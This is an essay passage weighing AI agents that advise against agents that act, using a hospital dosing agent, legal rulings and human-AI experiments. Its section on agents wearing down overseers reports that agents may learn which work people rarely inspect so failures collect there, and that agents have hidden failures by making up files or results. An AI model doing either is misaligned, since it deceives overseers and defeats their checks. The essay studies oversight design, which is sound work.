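The thresholds move with the circumstances:

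| Situation | Asks above | Acts above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.125 | 0.91 |
| The user can undo an unwanted action, so it costs only 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The user is busy, so every question costs 3 more | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| An unwanted action costs 300 | 0.125 | 0.99 |

The second row shows why supporters of supervised action care so much about reversible actions. An undo button lowers the threshold for acting from 0.91 to 0.25 without any improvement in the agent. The third row quantifies the argument about attention. When the user is busy, the agent should ask fewer questions and settle more of the doubtful cases itself, some by acting and some by doing nothing. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week and left the rest to them.

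The rule fails if p is wrong. A well-calibrated agent that reports 95 percent is right in about 95 percent of such cases. Suppose an agent reports 95 percent but is right in only 70 percent. It calculates that acting is worth 8 and goes ahead, but acting is really worth −2, while asking would have been worth 4.6. The rule also fails if the loss is wrong. If the agent's 95 percent is accurate but it assumes a loss of 30 from a mistake when the true loss is 300, it will act at an average loss of 5.5. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves, and a bad setting might open a calendar that nobody wanted. For a rare drug reaction, the hospital may know neither the probability nor the size of the loss.

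Another problem in the hospital is that p measures what the user wants, and a pharmacist can want the wrong dose. The hospital could replace p with the probability that the dose is right, but then asking is worth 7 and −1 only if the pharmacist reliably knows whether it is.

### Letting an agent earn more freedom

In practice, few organisations can put a number on every outcome, so they sort decisions into broad types. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from a research centre at MIT's business school, draws on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. It sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how far the data leave the answer open, and by risk, meaning how much harm a wrong answer does and how hard it is to reverse. Its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company with more than fifty agents:

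- **Low ambiguity, low risk:** automate. An agent picks out groups of customers for marketing campaigns.
- **Low ambiguity, high risk:** let the agent act within guardrails while people handle exceptions. Agents answer customers' questions and may be allowed to change a customer's plan, but they must never get a price wrong.
- **High ambiguity, low risk:** let people experiment with the agent. It drafts marketing ideas, and staff choose among them.
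- **High ambiguity, high risk:** people lead. An agent recommends how to manage power use across the network, and managers decide.

This is roughly Horvitz's rule with two levels each of probability and loss. The last type agrees with the FAA's guidance that automation should suggest an action rather than take it when a task is uncertain and risky. Supporters of advisory agents would object to the second type, because it allows an agent to take high-risk actions if the right answer is clear enough. Using a published table to adjust an antibiotic for kidney function would probably belong there, unless something unusual such as dialysis made the answer ambiguous. One NZ judged that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it, but the interviews don't test this against a comparison group.

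The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds that an agent's limits should change with its track record. Its companion report on agents assumes that nobody can approve each step in a long chain of actions. It therefore recommends that people make decisions at defined points, which the organisation chooses according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the work, review it in batches or use other AI systems to help check it. The organisation can relax the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". People must also be able to pause, redirect or stop the agent through controls that it cannot tamper with, and to reverse what it has done.

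One NZ similarly introduces agents to small groups of customers first, and every agent has a named manager who answers for its results. For the hospital, graduated autonomy might mean starting at version (c) and moving to (d) for one drug after some months of correct proposals.

However, a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent makes 300 dose changes without an error, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 percent, and only for similar patients. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free changes. Earned autonomy therefore works badly for rare, disastrous mistakes, though it works well for frequent, minor ones, which show up quickly. A new version of the underlying model may also make the old record irrelevant.

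### Harms that nobody foresaw

The main objection to supervised action is that whoever sets the limits must foresee the harmful action. Foster explains why this is hard with current agents. Developers write an ordinary program's policy and can inspect it beforehand, but a language-model agent plans its actions after it receives the goal and may combine its tools in ways nobody foresaw. Testing every plan it might produce may be impossible.

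Suppose the hospital forbids the agent to cut any dose by more than 25 percent. The agent cuts a patient's current dose by 25 percent three times in one morning, leaving the patient on 42 percent of the original dose. The rule allows this because the person who wrote it was thinking about single actions.

Foster replies that designers should enforce the important limits outside the agent, in a small piece of ordinary software that people can check thoroughly, rather than try to predict the agent's plans. The hospital's ordering system could refuse any order that takes the patient's total daily dose outside a safe range. This would stop the third cut whatever reasoning led to it, as well as a single large cut or a typing error. The designers have to state which results are unacceptable, but they don't have to imagine every way those results could come about. They can also give the agent a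 short list of permitted actions and refuse everything else, including actions nobody thought of.

This answers much of the objection, but shortening the list of permitted actions leaves less that the agent can do and an adviser can't, which weakens Gwern's economic argument. The reply also covers only harms that someone can express as a condition the software can check. For example, a dose can be inside the safe range and still be wrong for a patient who starts dialysis this afternoon. The ordering system will accept the dose, and under version (e) the pharmacist who knows about the dialysis will learn of the change only after the agent has made it.

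## The view that human sign-off protects only under certain conditions

An approval gate might not save the dialysis patient either. A hurried pharmacist who doesn't know about the dialysis could accept the same dose under version (c), or copy it into an order under version (b). People who hold the third view argue from cases like this that a person's presence is little evidence of safety, whether the agent advises or acts, until someone has shown that the person can notice a mistake and stop it.

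### Rules that take the reviewer for granted

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that call for people to oversee public-sector software. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others let software advise as long as an official is free to disagree. The strictest texts require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can override the software, understands how it works and weighs the other evidence, but none of these texts defines "meaningful". Policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works. Green interprets the research as showing that people often accept wrong advice and overrule good advice.

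If Green is right, a rule that requires a human reviewer leaves the danger in place while making the software easier to approve. One of Green's examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again within two years. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it at sentencing if they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the program. The court upheld the sentence in the case before it because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but could still allow it because judges kept their discretion.

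The earlier example of a mediocre reviewer facing high stakes supports Green's view. The organisation had a safeguard in theory but would have done better to leave the agent switched off.

Green also argues that these rules move blame to the people with the least control. Detroit police arrested a man based on a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief both faulted the officers, and the chief said on television that he blamed the investigation rather than the technology. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose and supplied the system.

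Green argues that even a perfect reviewer would not justify some systems. If officers caught every false match, the police would still have a surveillance tool that several American cities have banned. This is a moral objection to certain uses of software, and it doesn't apply to an agent that adjusts antibiotics, which few people would oppose in principle.

Green proposes replacing these rules with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the software at all, with evidence that any human check it relies on works. It could start using the software only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. How much the software should do would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Green would leave the decision entirely to people if discretion matters and the software is untrustworthy. Where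 the software is trustworthy and the decision follows clear rules, Green would let the software do most of the work, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Green therefore does not fully agree with those who want agents only to advise. If tests showed that the hospital's agent applied a published dosing table reliably, Green's scheme might support version (e).

Green's evidence comes mostly from software that gives a single score or match, and it is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. It includes a child-welfare screening program in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of its errors, and experiments in which people did better after making their own preliminary decision. Human sign-off evidently works better under some arrangements than others.

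### Four conditions for a working check

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to say which arrangements these are. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Someone who meets all four conditions counts as an effective overseer. The conditions apply to version (c) of the hospital agent as follows:

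| Condition | What it requires | How the pharmacist in version (c) could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | The system sends every refused order back to the queue until somebody accepts it |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies | The screen shows the kidney result but not whether the agent knew about the dialysis |
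| Self-control | The person can pay attention, choose an action and carry it out | At two hundred orders an hour, the pharmacist has 18 seconds for each and is ten hours into a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due | The hospital pays a bonus for clearing the queue |

If an order keeps coming back after someone refuses it, refusing is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a control that only seems to make a difference. Their own examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. An option can be real even if using it has bad consequences for the overseer. For example, halting a production line for no reason does stop the line, even though the person who did it will be in trouble.

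Since a person needs all four conditions, strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. An excellent trace would do the pharmacist little good in 18 seconds. A single change can also both help and harm. If the hospital requires a written reason for each refusal, the pharmacist may check more carefully, but may also accept a doubtful dose because the doubt is hard to put into words. Sterz and colleagues raise this risk for overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule a system.

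The choice between versions of the hospital agent mainly affects the human's causal power. The human's knowledge, attention and motives depend on the screen, the staffing and the pay, which could be good or bad in any version. A rested pharmacist who reads every report under (e) and can reverse a change in time may therefore protect patients better than an exhausted one who approves every order under (c).

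The conditions also matter for blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This supports the earlier objection that a pharmacist's signature doesn't guarantee an answerable decision-maker. Overseers' own feelings may also fit this account. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. However, these feelings don't show who could have prevented the crash.

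Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions program need different kinds of control. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. As a result, the conditions are more useful for explaining why a check fails than for certifying that one works. A hospital can see that 18 seconds is too short, but it can't determine from the definition whether three minutes would be enough.

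Some of the conditions are also easier to arrange than others. A designer can add a stop button but can't ensure that the overseer has good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, suggests that designing oversight work to be motivating and satisfying could make good intentions more likely.

### How agents may wear down their overseers

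A hospital that meets the four conditions on the first day may not keep meeting them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents damage the abilities overseers need, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh also wrote the 2025 paper in which they preferred semi-autonomous agents to fully autonomous ones. The new paper is partly a warning that the human control they wanted doesn't last in products as companies now build them.

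On this view, someone who gives an agent a task wants it done but must also supervise the agent. The agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them, and keeps stopping to ask for permission. After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work, so they get less practice at the skills needed to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system does more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared for its rare failures.

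Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add a feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers often train models on human feedback, and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. Suppose tired pharmacists accept orders that come with a short, confident summary and query the ones with a long list of doubts. Training on those approvals would favour short, confident summaries, which the next pharmacists would find even easier to accept, even if no developer intended this. An agent might also learn which parts of its work people rarely inspect, so that its failures collect there. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it, but each step is plausible, and research has found agents that hide failures by making up files or results.

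Their remedies for developers include these:

- The user records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- At high-stakes moments the system asks a question such as what evidence would change the user's mind.
- The agent has a defined range of actions that need no approval, so that it asks less often.
- The agent finishes a sensible unit of work and presents it for review as a whole, after ordinary software has checked whatever needs no judgement.

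Organisations that use agents would have to give overseers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also have to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and avoid appointing overseers who benefit from an approval. Having the pharmacist write down a dose before seeing the agent's would be a small change, and would also preserve some practice at calculating doses.

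Some of these remedies favour acting agents, since an agent that asks for approval less often must be free to do more between requests. Others, such as writing the dose first, make each review longer. A hospital would probably have to hold fewer reviews and spend more time on each.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as it goes. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and some of the evidence that they are struggling is self-reported. A second objection is that better explanations and logs would be enough. The reply to this is stronger, because an explanation can't help a reviewer who is too tired to read it, and a persuasive one may anchor the reviewer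 to the agent's answer. A third objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on inattentive people's ratings is an unreliable way to get them.

The paper admits that users may dislike a system that makes them work harder. It collects remedies from many fields and argues for using several together, but no one has yet tested the combination.

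### Where the law draws the line

Legislators and courts have had to decide when a person's involvement counts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. If this rule is read literally, one click by an employee would take a decision outside it. Green thinks the rule invites rubber-stamping.

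SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a person's ability to repay, and a lender refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued in effect that it had only supplied information and the lender had decided. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An adviser with no power over the loan can therefore be the legal decision-maker.

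Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, identifies two grounds for the ruling. The first was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the German court that referred the case. The second was the gap in protection that would arise if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic. An applicant could then lose that right against SCHUFA, and the lender would be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

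In the hospital, the first ground could apply even to version (b), if the agent's recommendation nearly always determines what pharmacists order. The second ground is weaker there, because the hospital runs the agent and employs the pharmacist, so a patient can ask the same institution about both. How a court would treat advice that stays within one organisation is less clear than the SCHUFA ruling may suggest.

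A later ruling covers what a person may learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

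The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The company can inspect the formula behind a conventional credit score. A hospital whose agent runs on a language model can change the kidney result and see whether the dose changes, but it can't assume that the reasons in the trace produced the dose.

The GDPR rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

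#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers high-risk systems even if they only give advice. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a particular concern with systems that provide recommendations. For remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

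Sterz and colleagues analysed the article shortly before the Act became law and found that most of it matches their conditions. For example, the stop button and the power to disregard an output provide causal power. The researchers found little in the article about intentions and nothing about understanding the system's inputs. The omission of inputs matters in the hospital, where the agent's output may be clear but the problem is that nobody gave it the dialysis schedule.

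No supplier has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the article's application from August 2026 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, which include hiring and credit assessment. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety law, a group that includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. If the hospital's agent counts as a high-risk medical device, the later date applies.

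Two further exceptions in the amendments could matter to the hospital. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission may also limit the oversight requirements for certain products if other EU safety law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify these products.

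#### The United Kingdom and the United States

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This provision replaced the UK's version of the GDPR rule on 5 February 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, which describes the old rule as a default ban on automated decisions. The new law is more permissive, but when software alone makes a significant decision, an organisation must tell people about it and let them comment, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. An organisation can no longer avoid these duties by having someone rubber-stamp the decision, although the definition sets no minimum for meaningful involvement. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

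In the United States, a similar distinction determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports health professionals. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also offer recommendations to a professional and let that professional "independently review the basis" for them, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

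Version (b) might pass this test if the screen showed the kidney result, the dosing rule and any missing data. Versions (d) and (e) would not, because they change orders instead of supporting a professional's decision. The American test therefore gives designers a reason to show the grounds for a recommendation, which the case for advisory agents also requires. But the test applies only to what the software is designed to allow, so a vendor could meet it and still sell the product to a hospital where nobody has time to open the explanation.

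### An adviser whose advice people follow 99 times in 100

Suppose the hospital runs version (b) and the pharmacists order the recommended dose in 990 of 1,000 cases. It is tempting to conclude that the agent decides and the pharmacists only do the typing. The rate alone can't show this. Let b be the share of recommendations that are wrong. As before, c is the share of wrong ones that the pharmacists catch, and r is the share of right ones that they refuse by mistake. Then:

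refusal rate = b × c + (1 − b) × r

The hospital knows only that the left side is 0.01, and very different situations produce that number:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | What the pharmacists refuse | Wrong doses ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful pharmacists | 10 | the 10 wrong ones | 0 |
| Good agent, inattentive pharmacists | 10 | 10 at random | about 10 |
| Poor agent, inattentive pharmacists | 100 | 10 of the wrong ones | 90 |
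| Perfect agent, mistaken pharmacists | 0 | 10 right ones | 0 |

Whether a pharmacist makes the decision depends on what they would have done if the recommendation had been different. The careful pharmacists do decide, since they would have refused any of the other 990 doses had it been wrong. When refusals are random, the pharmacists' answer does not depend on the dose, so the agent in effect makes the decision. Two competent pharmacists who work separately from the same dosing table will also agree nearly every time, though neither decides for the other.

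For the same reason, frequent disagreement doesn't prove that oversight is real. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would disagree half the time without protecting anyone. According to Green, European and British data protection authorities have nevertheless advised that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. This advice gives careful reviewers of a good agent a reason to cause harm by rejecting correct recommendations. If the agent is right 99 percent of the time, pharmacists who wanted to agree with it only 95 percent of the time would have to refuse at least 40 correct doses in every 1,000. Green argues that an agency that doesn't trust its software without frequent overrides should improve the software or stop using it.

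The test in the SCHUFA ruling is whether the lender draws strongly on the score, so the rate isn't decisive there either, although the ruling's phrase "in almost all cases" sounds close to 99 percent. A lender that assessed every applicant from scratch and happened to agree with SCHUFA would have the same rate without drawing on the score. A very high rate therefore gives a court or regulator good reason to ask how people reach their decisions, and the organisation should be able to answer with better evidence than the number of refusals.

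To find out, the hospital could plant errors, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest. It could insert 50 wrong doses among the real recommendations and block them before they reached a patient. The careful pharmacists in the table would catch nearly all of them. Those who refuse at random would catch one at most, on average, and those who catch a tenth of a poor agent's errors would catch about five. The hospital could also ask pharmacists to record their own dose before seeing the agent's, then check how often they switch and whether switching improved the dose. Review times are weaker evidence, but it is a bad sign if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones.

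These tests have problems too. Unless the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones, the tests measure only how well people spot obvious mistakes. Managers could use the results to punish staff, and pharmacists who expect a test may look for planted errors instead of thinking about the patient. The hospital also has to find out why someone missed an error. If a planted dose is wrong only because of a dialysis session that doesn't appear on any screen, even a careful pharmacist may accept it, and the remedy is to connect the dialysis schedule to the system.

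## Do people with advice do better than agents that act alone?

Planted errors would show the hospital how many wrong doses its pharmacists catch, but not whether patients would do better if the agent acted alone, because pharmacists can also change doses that were right. To find that out, an experiment has to score the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice on the same task. Such experiments show fairly consistently that advised people usually do better than unaided people but, on average, worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

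### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly about advice. To compare different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary). People with advice outperformed people without it by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

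The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, advice improved their scores by 0.46. Where the AI did better, people with advice scored 0.54 below it. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with advice.

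The AI made 27 mistakes in every 100 answers on both tasks. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of them. With the hotel reviews, they must have replaced at least four right answers with wrong ones, plus one more for every mistake they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust advice about it.

"The better of the two" is a hard benchmark because researchers identify the better one after seeing the scores, while a hospital has to choose in advance. When the scores are close, luck also makes the higher scorer look slightly better than it is. Still, a hospital with good evidence that its agent is more accurate than its pharmacists should expect to lose some of that advantage if it uses the agent only for advice.

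Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers released an update that covers only generative AI, the kind that includes language models. For Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The pattern barely changed:

| Advised people compared with | 2024 analysis (95% interval) | 2026 analysis (95% interval) |
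|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of person or AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals in the second row overlap, so these figures don't show that the shortfall has grown. The 2026 figure in that row uses only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that included a score for the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models are probably older than the agents a hospital could buy now. If newer models outperform people by more, the 2024 results suggest that advised people will fall further short of them, except where people have information the model lacks.

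Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it supports dividing the work, an option people tend to overlook when choosing between an agent that advises and one that acts. For example, the agent could handle standard antibiotic orders by itself while the pharmacist handled dialysis patients without it, and neither would review the other's work.

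Some experiments have found that people add a good deal to what an AI can do alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly. With help from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, they did better than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker than GPT-4o when the models worked alone, helped people nearly as much.

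### Why people waste good advice

In an experiment with chest X-rays, people gave the AI's advice less weight than it deserved, one of the researchers told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its output made them less accurate than having no help. They also treated its output as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same image. Two readers of one blurred image can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true of a pharmacist and an agent who both rely on a chart that omits the patient's dialysis.

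Another possible reason is that people in these experiments rarely found out whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that most of the experiments gave participants no such feedback. The experiments that gave feedback had somewhat better results, although the evidence for this difference is tentative. If the lack of feedback is the explanation, advised people should improve with experience. But many pharmacists don't get this feedback either, because a patient who received a slightly wrong dose may recover anyway or move to another ward.

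The evidence in medicine is thin. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of predictive tools from before 2025. Only 24 percent tested a tool prospectively, on new patients rather than old records, and 64 percent reported only technical scores. On average, the tools correctly ruled out 82 percent of non-cases but detected only 66 percent of true cases, which makes them poor candidates for acting alone.

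Waldock and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which conventional decision-support software improved antibiotic prescribing. This supports giving the pharmacist version (b) rather than no agent, but it doesn't show whether (b) is better than (e), because the software never prescribed by itself.

### Advice and action in a bargaining game

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues did let an AI act. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour and have private values for most of the colours. On each turn, one player offers a swap, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. After nine turns, players keep whatever value they have gained. A large swap can benefit both sides if they value the colours differently, but people can't see each other's values and tend to play safe by offering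 small, even swaps.

All 243 participants played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order. Everyone in a group had the same kind of help and could ignore it on any turn. With the Delegate, a player could read the AI's reasons but couldn't change or stop its move. The researchers scored each group by its total gain as a share of the most it could have gained if all the values had been public. Earlier groups of people without AI had scored 0.537, and groups of only AI players scored 0.595 in simulation.

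| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Group score, compared with earlier groups without AI (95% interval, from the standard errors) | +0.006 (−0.07 to 0.08) | +0.026 (−0.05 to 0.10) | +0.084 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Joint gain from a trade that a player proposed with AI help | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain from a trade that a player proposed without it | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

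Players liked the Advisor best, and 21 percent wanted no AI at all. Only the Delegate clearly raised group scores, by about 16 percent of the earlier groups' result. This gain is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033), but when the researchers corrected for making three such comparisons, p rose to 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the gain significant.

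Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter" for the weak results of the Advisor and Coach roles. In Advisor games, players asked for help with 55 percent of their offers. They changed 29 percent of the suggestions, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. Coach users were harder to influence. Only 30.5 percent changed an offer after reading the comments, and when answering someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96 percent of the time. The Delegate's offers went out as the model wrote them.

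This explains only part of the gap. Offers that players made with the Advisor's help were nearly as good as the Delegate's and led to nearly as many trades (158 against 160). Most of the difference came from offers that players made on their own, which were worth 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bolder offers improved everyone's trading, but they acknowledge that stronger bargainers may have chosen to make their own offers when the only alternative was to give up control. If so, removing the filter explains less of the difference.

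The game also provides some evidence on Acemoglu's fear of agents that never compromise. The model was instructed to win as much as possible for its own player. Yet in Delegate games, players who never used it to make an offer scored slightly higher than those who did (0.218 against 0.201, on the individual version of the scale). The agent gained by proposing trades that others wanted. But nobody had trained it to hold out for everything, which is the case that worries Acemoglu.

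The experiment has several limits, which Zhu and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The model took about 10.5 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left Advisor and Coach users less time to think but didn't disadvantage Delegate users. Players didn't know when an offer came from an AI, and might have been warier if they had. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so comparisons with them are less reliable than comparisons among the three kinds of help.

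The most serious limit for the hospital is that the AI was better than the players and made no disastrous proposals, so the players had almost nothing to catch. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the agent act after a veto window, as in version (d), but they didn't test this.

### When the automation fails

In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2022) tested a task in which the automation did fail. Participants tracked vessels in a submarine simulation. The automation recommended actions to some participants and carried them out for others. The automation that acted did its task perfectly until it failed, but its operators were less likely to notice the failure than people who had been receiving recommendations, perhaps because people must look at a recommendation to carry it out.

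*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a similar result with pilots. In one version the computer found and identified a target but left the pilot to release the weapon, and in another it did everything. Pilots who kept the final action responded faster on a monitoring task.

A 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while everything ran normally. When the automation failed, they performed worse and had less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system was doing. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in normal running and −0.34 after a failure. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and the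 meta-analysis is the main evidence for it. In a later reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the meta-analysis, which three of them co-wrote.

The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the hospital, that is the step from (a), which flags a result, to (b), which recommends a dose. Supporters of advisory agents usually draw the line later, between recommending and acting. The submarine experiment suggests that something is also lost at that later step, but the meta-analysis suggests that an agent can leave its operator unprepared even if it only makes recommendations.

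Most participants in those 18 experiments were students doing fairly simple tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, which would make laboratory tasks a poor guide to control rooms.

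Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure, because the fault was in a plant valve and not in the automation. The automation, which guided crews through procedures, kept working and may well have helped them deal with the valve. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The awareness test asked which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether the effect occurs in complex real work.

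Their first objection is the strongest, and it separates two dangers in the hospital. If a patient's kidneys suddenly get worse, an agent that works properly should help the pharmacist respond, as the automation helped the crews. If the agent starts using the wrong dosing table, the pharmacist is in the position of the submarine operators, and the nuclear experiment offers little reassurance. The control-room experiment by Balfe and colleagues in *Impact of Automation* doesn't remove this problem either. Operators felt less workload and performed most consistently at the highest level of automation, even during disruptions, but this doesn't show that they would notice if the automation were wrong.

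### Flagging a decision or recommending one

If the steepest loss comes when a system starts choosing actions, it might be better for the system to flag important decisions and leave the choice to the person. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles, and describe the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* In some games, an "action signal" showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, an "attention signal" at the same kinds of moments indicated only that the decision was important. In a third set of games, players had no help.

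Players did better with either signal than with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more than attention signals did, but players made more mistakes in the moves that followed and took longer over them. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. Attention signals made players slow down, which led to stronger play afterwards. Expert players got more than 70 percent of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Weaker players got less, presumably because knowing that a move mattered didn't help them much if they couldn't find the right one.

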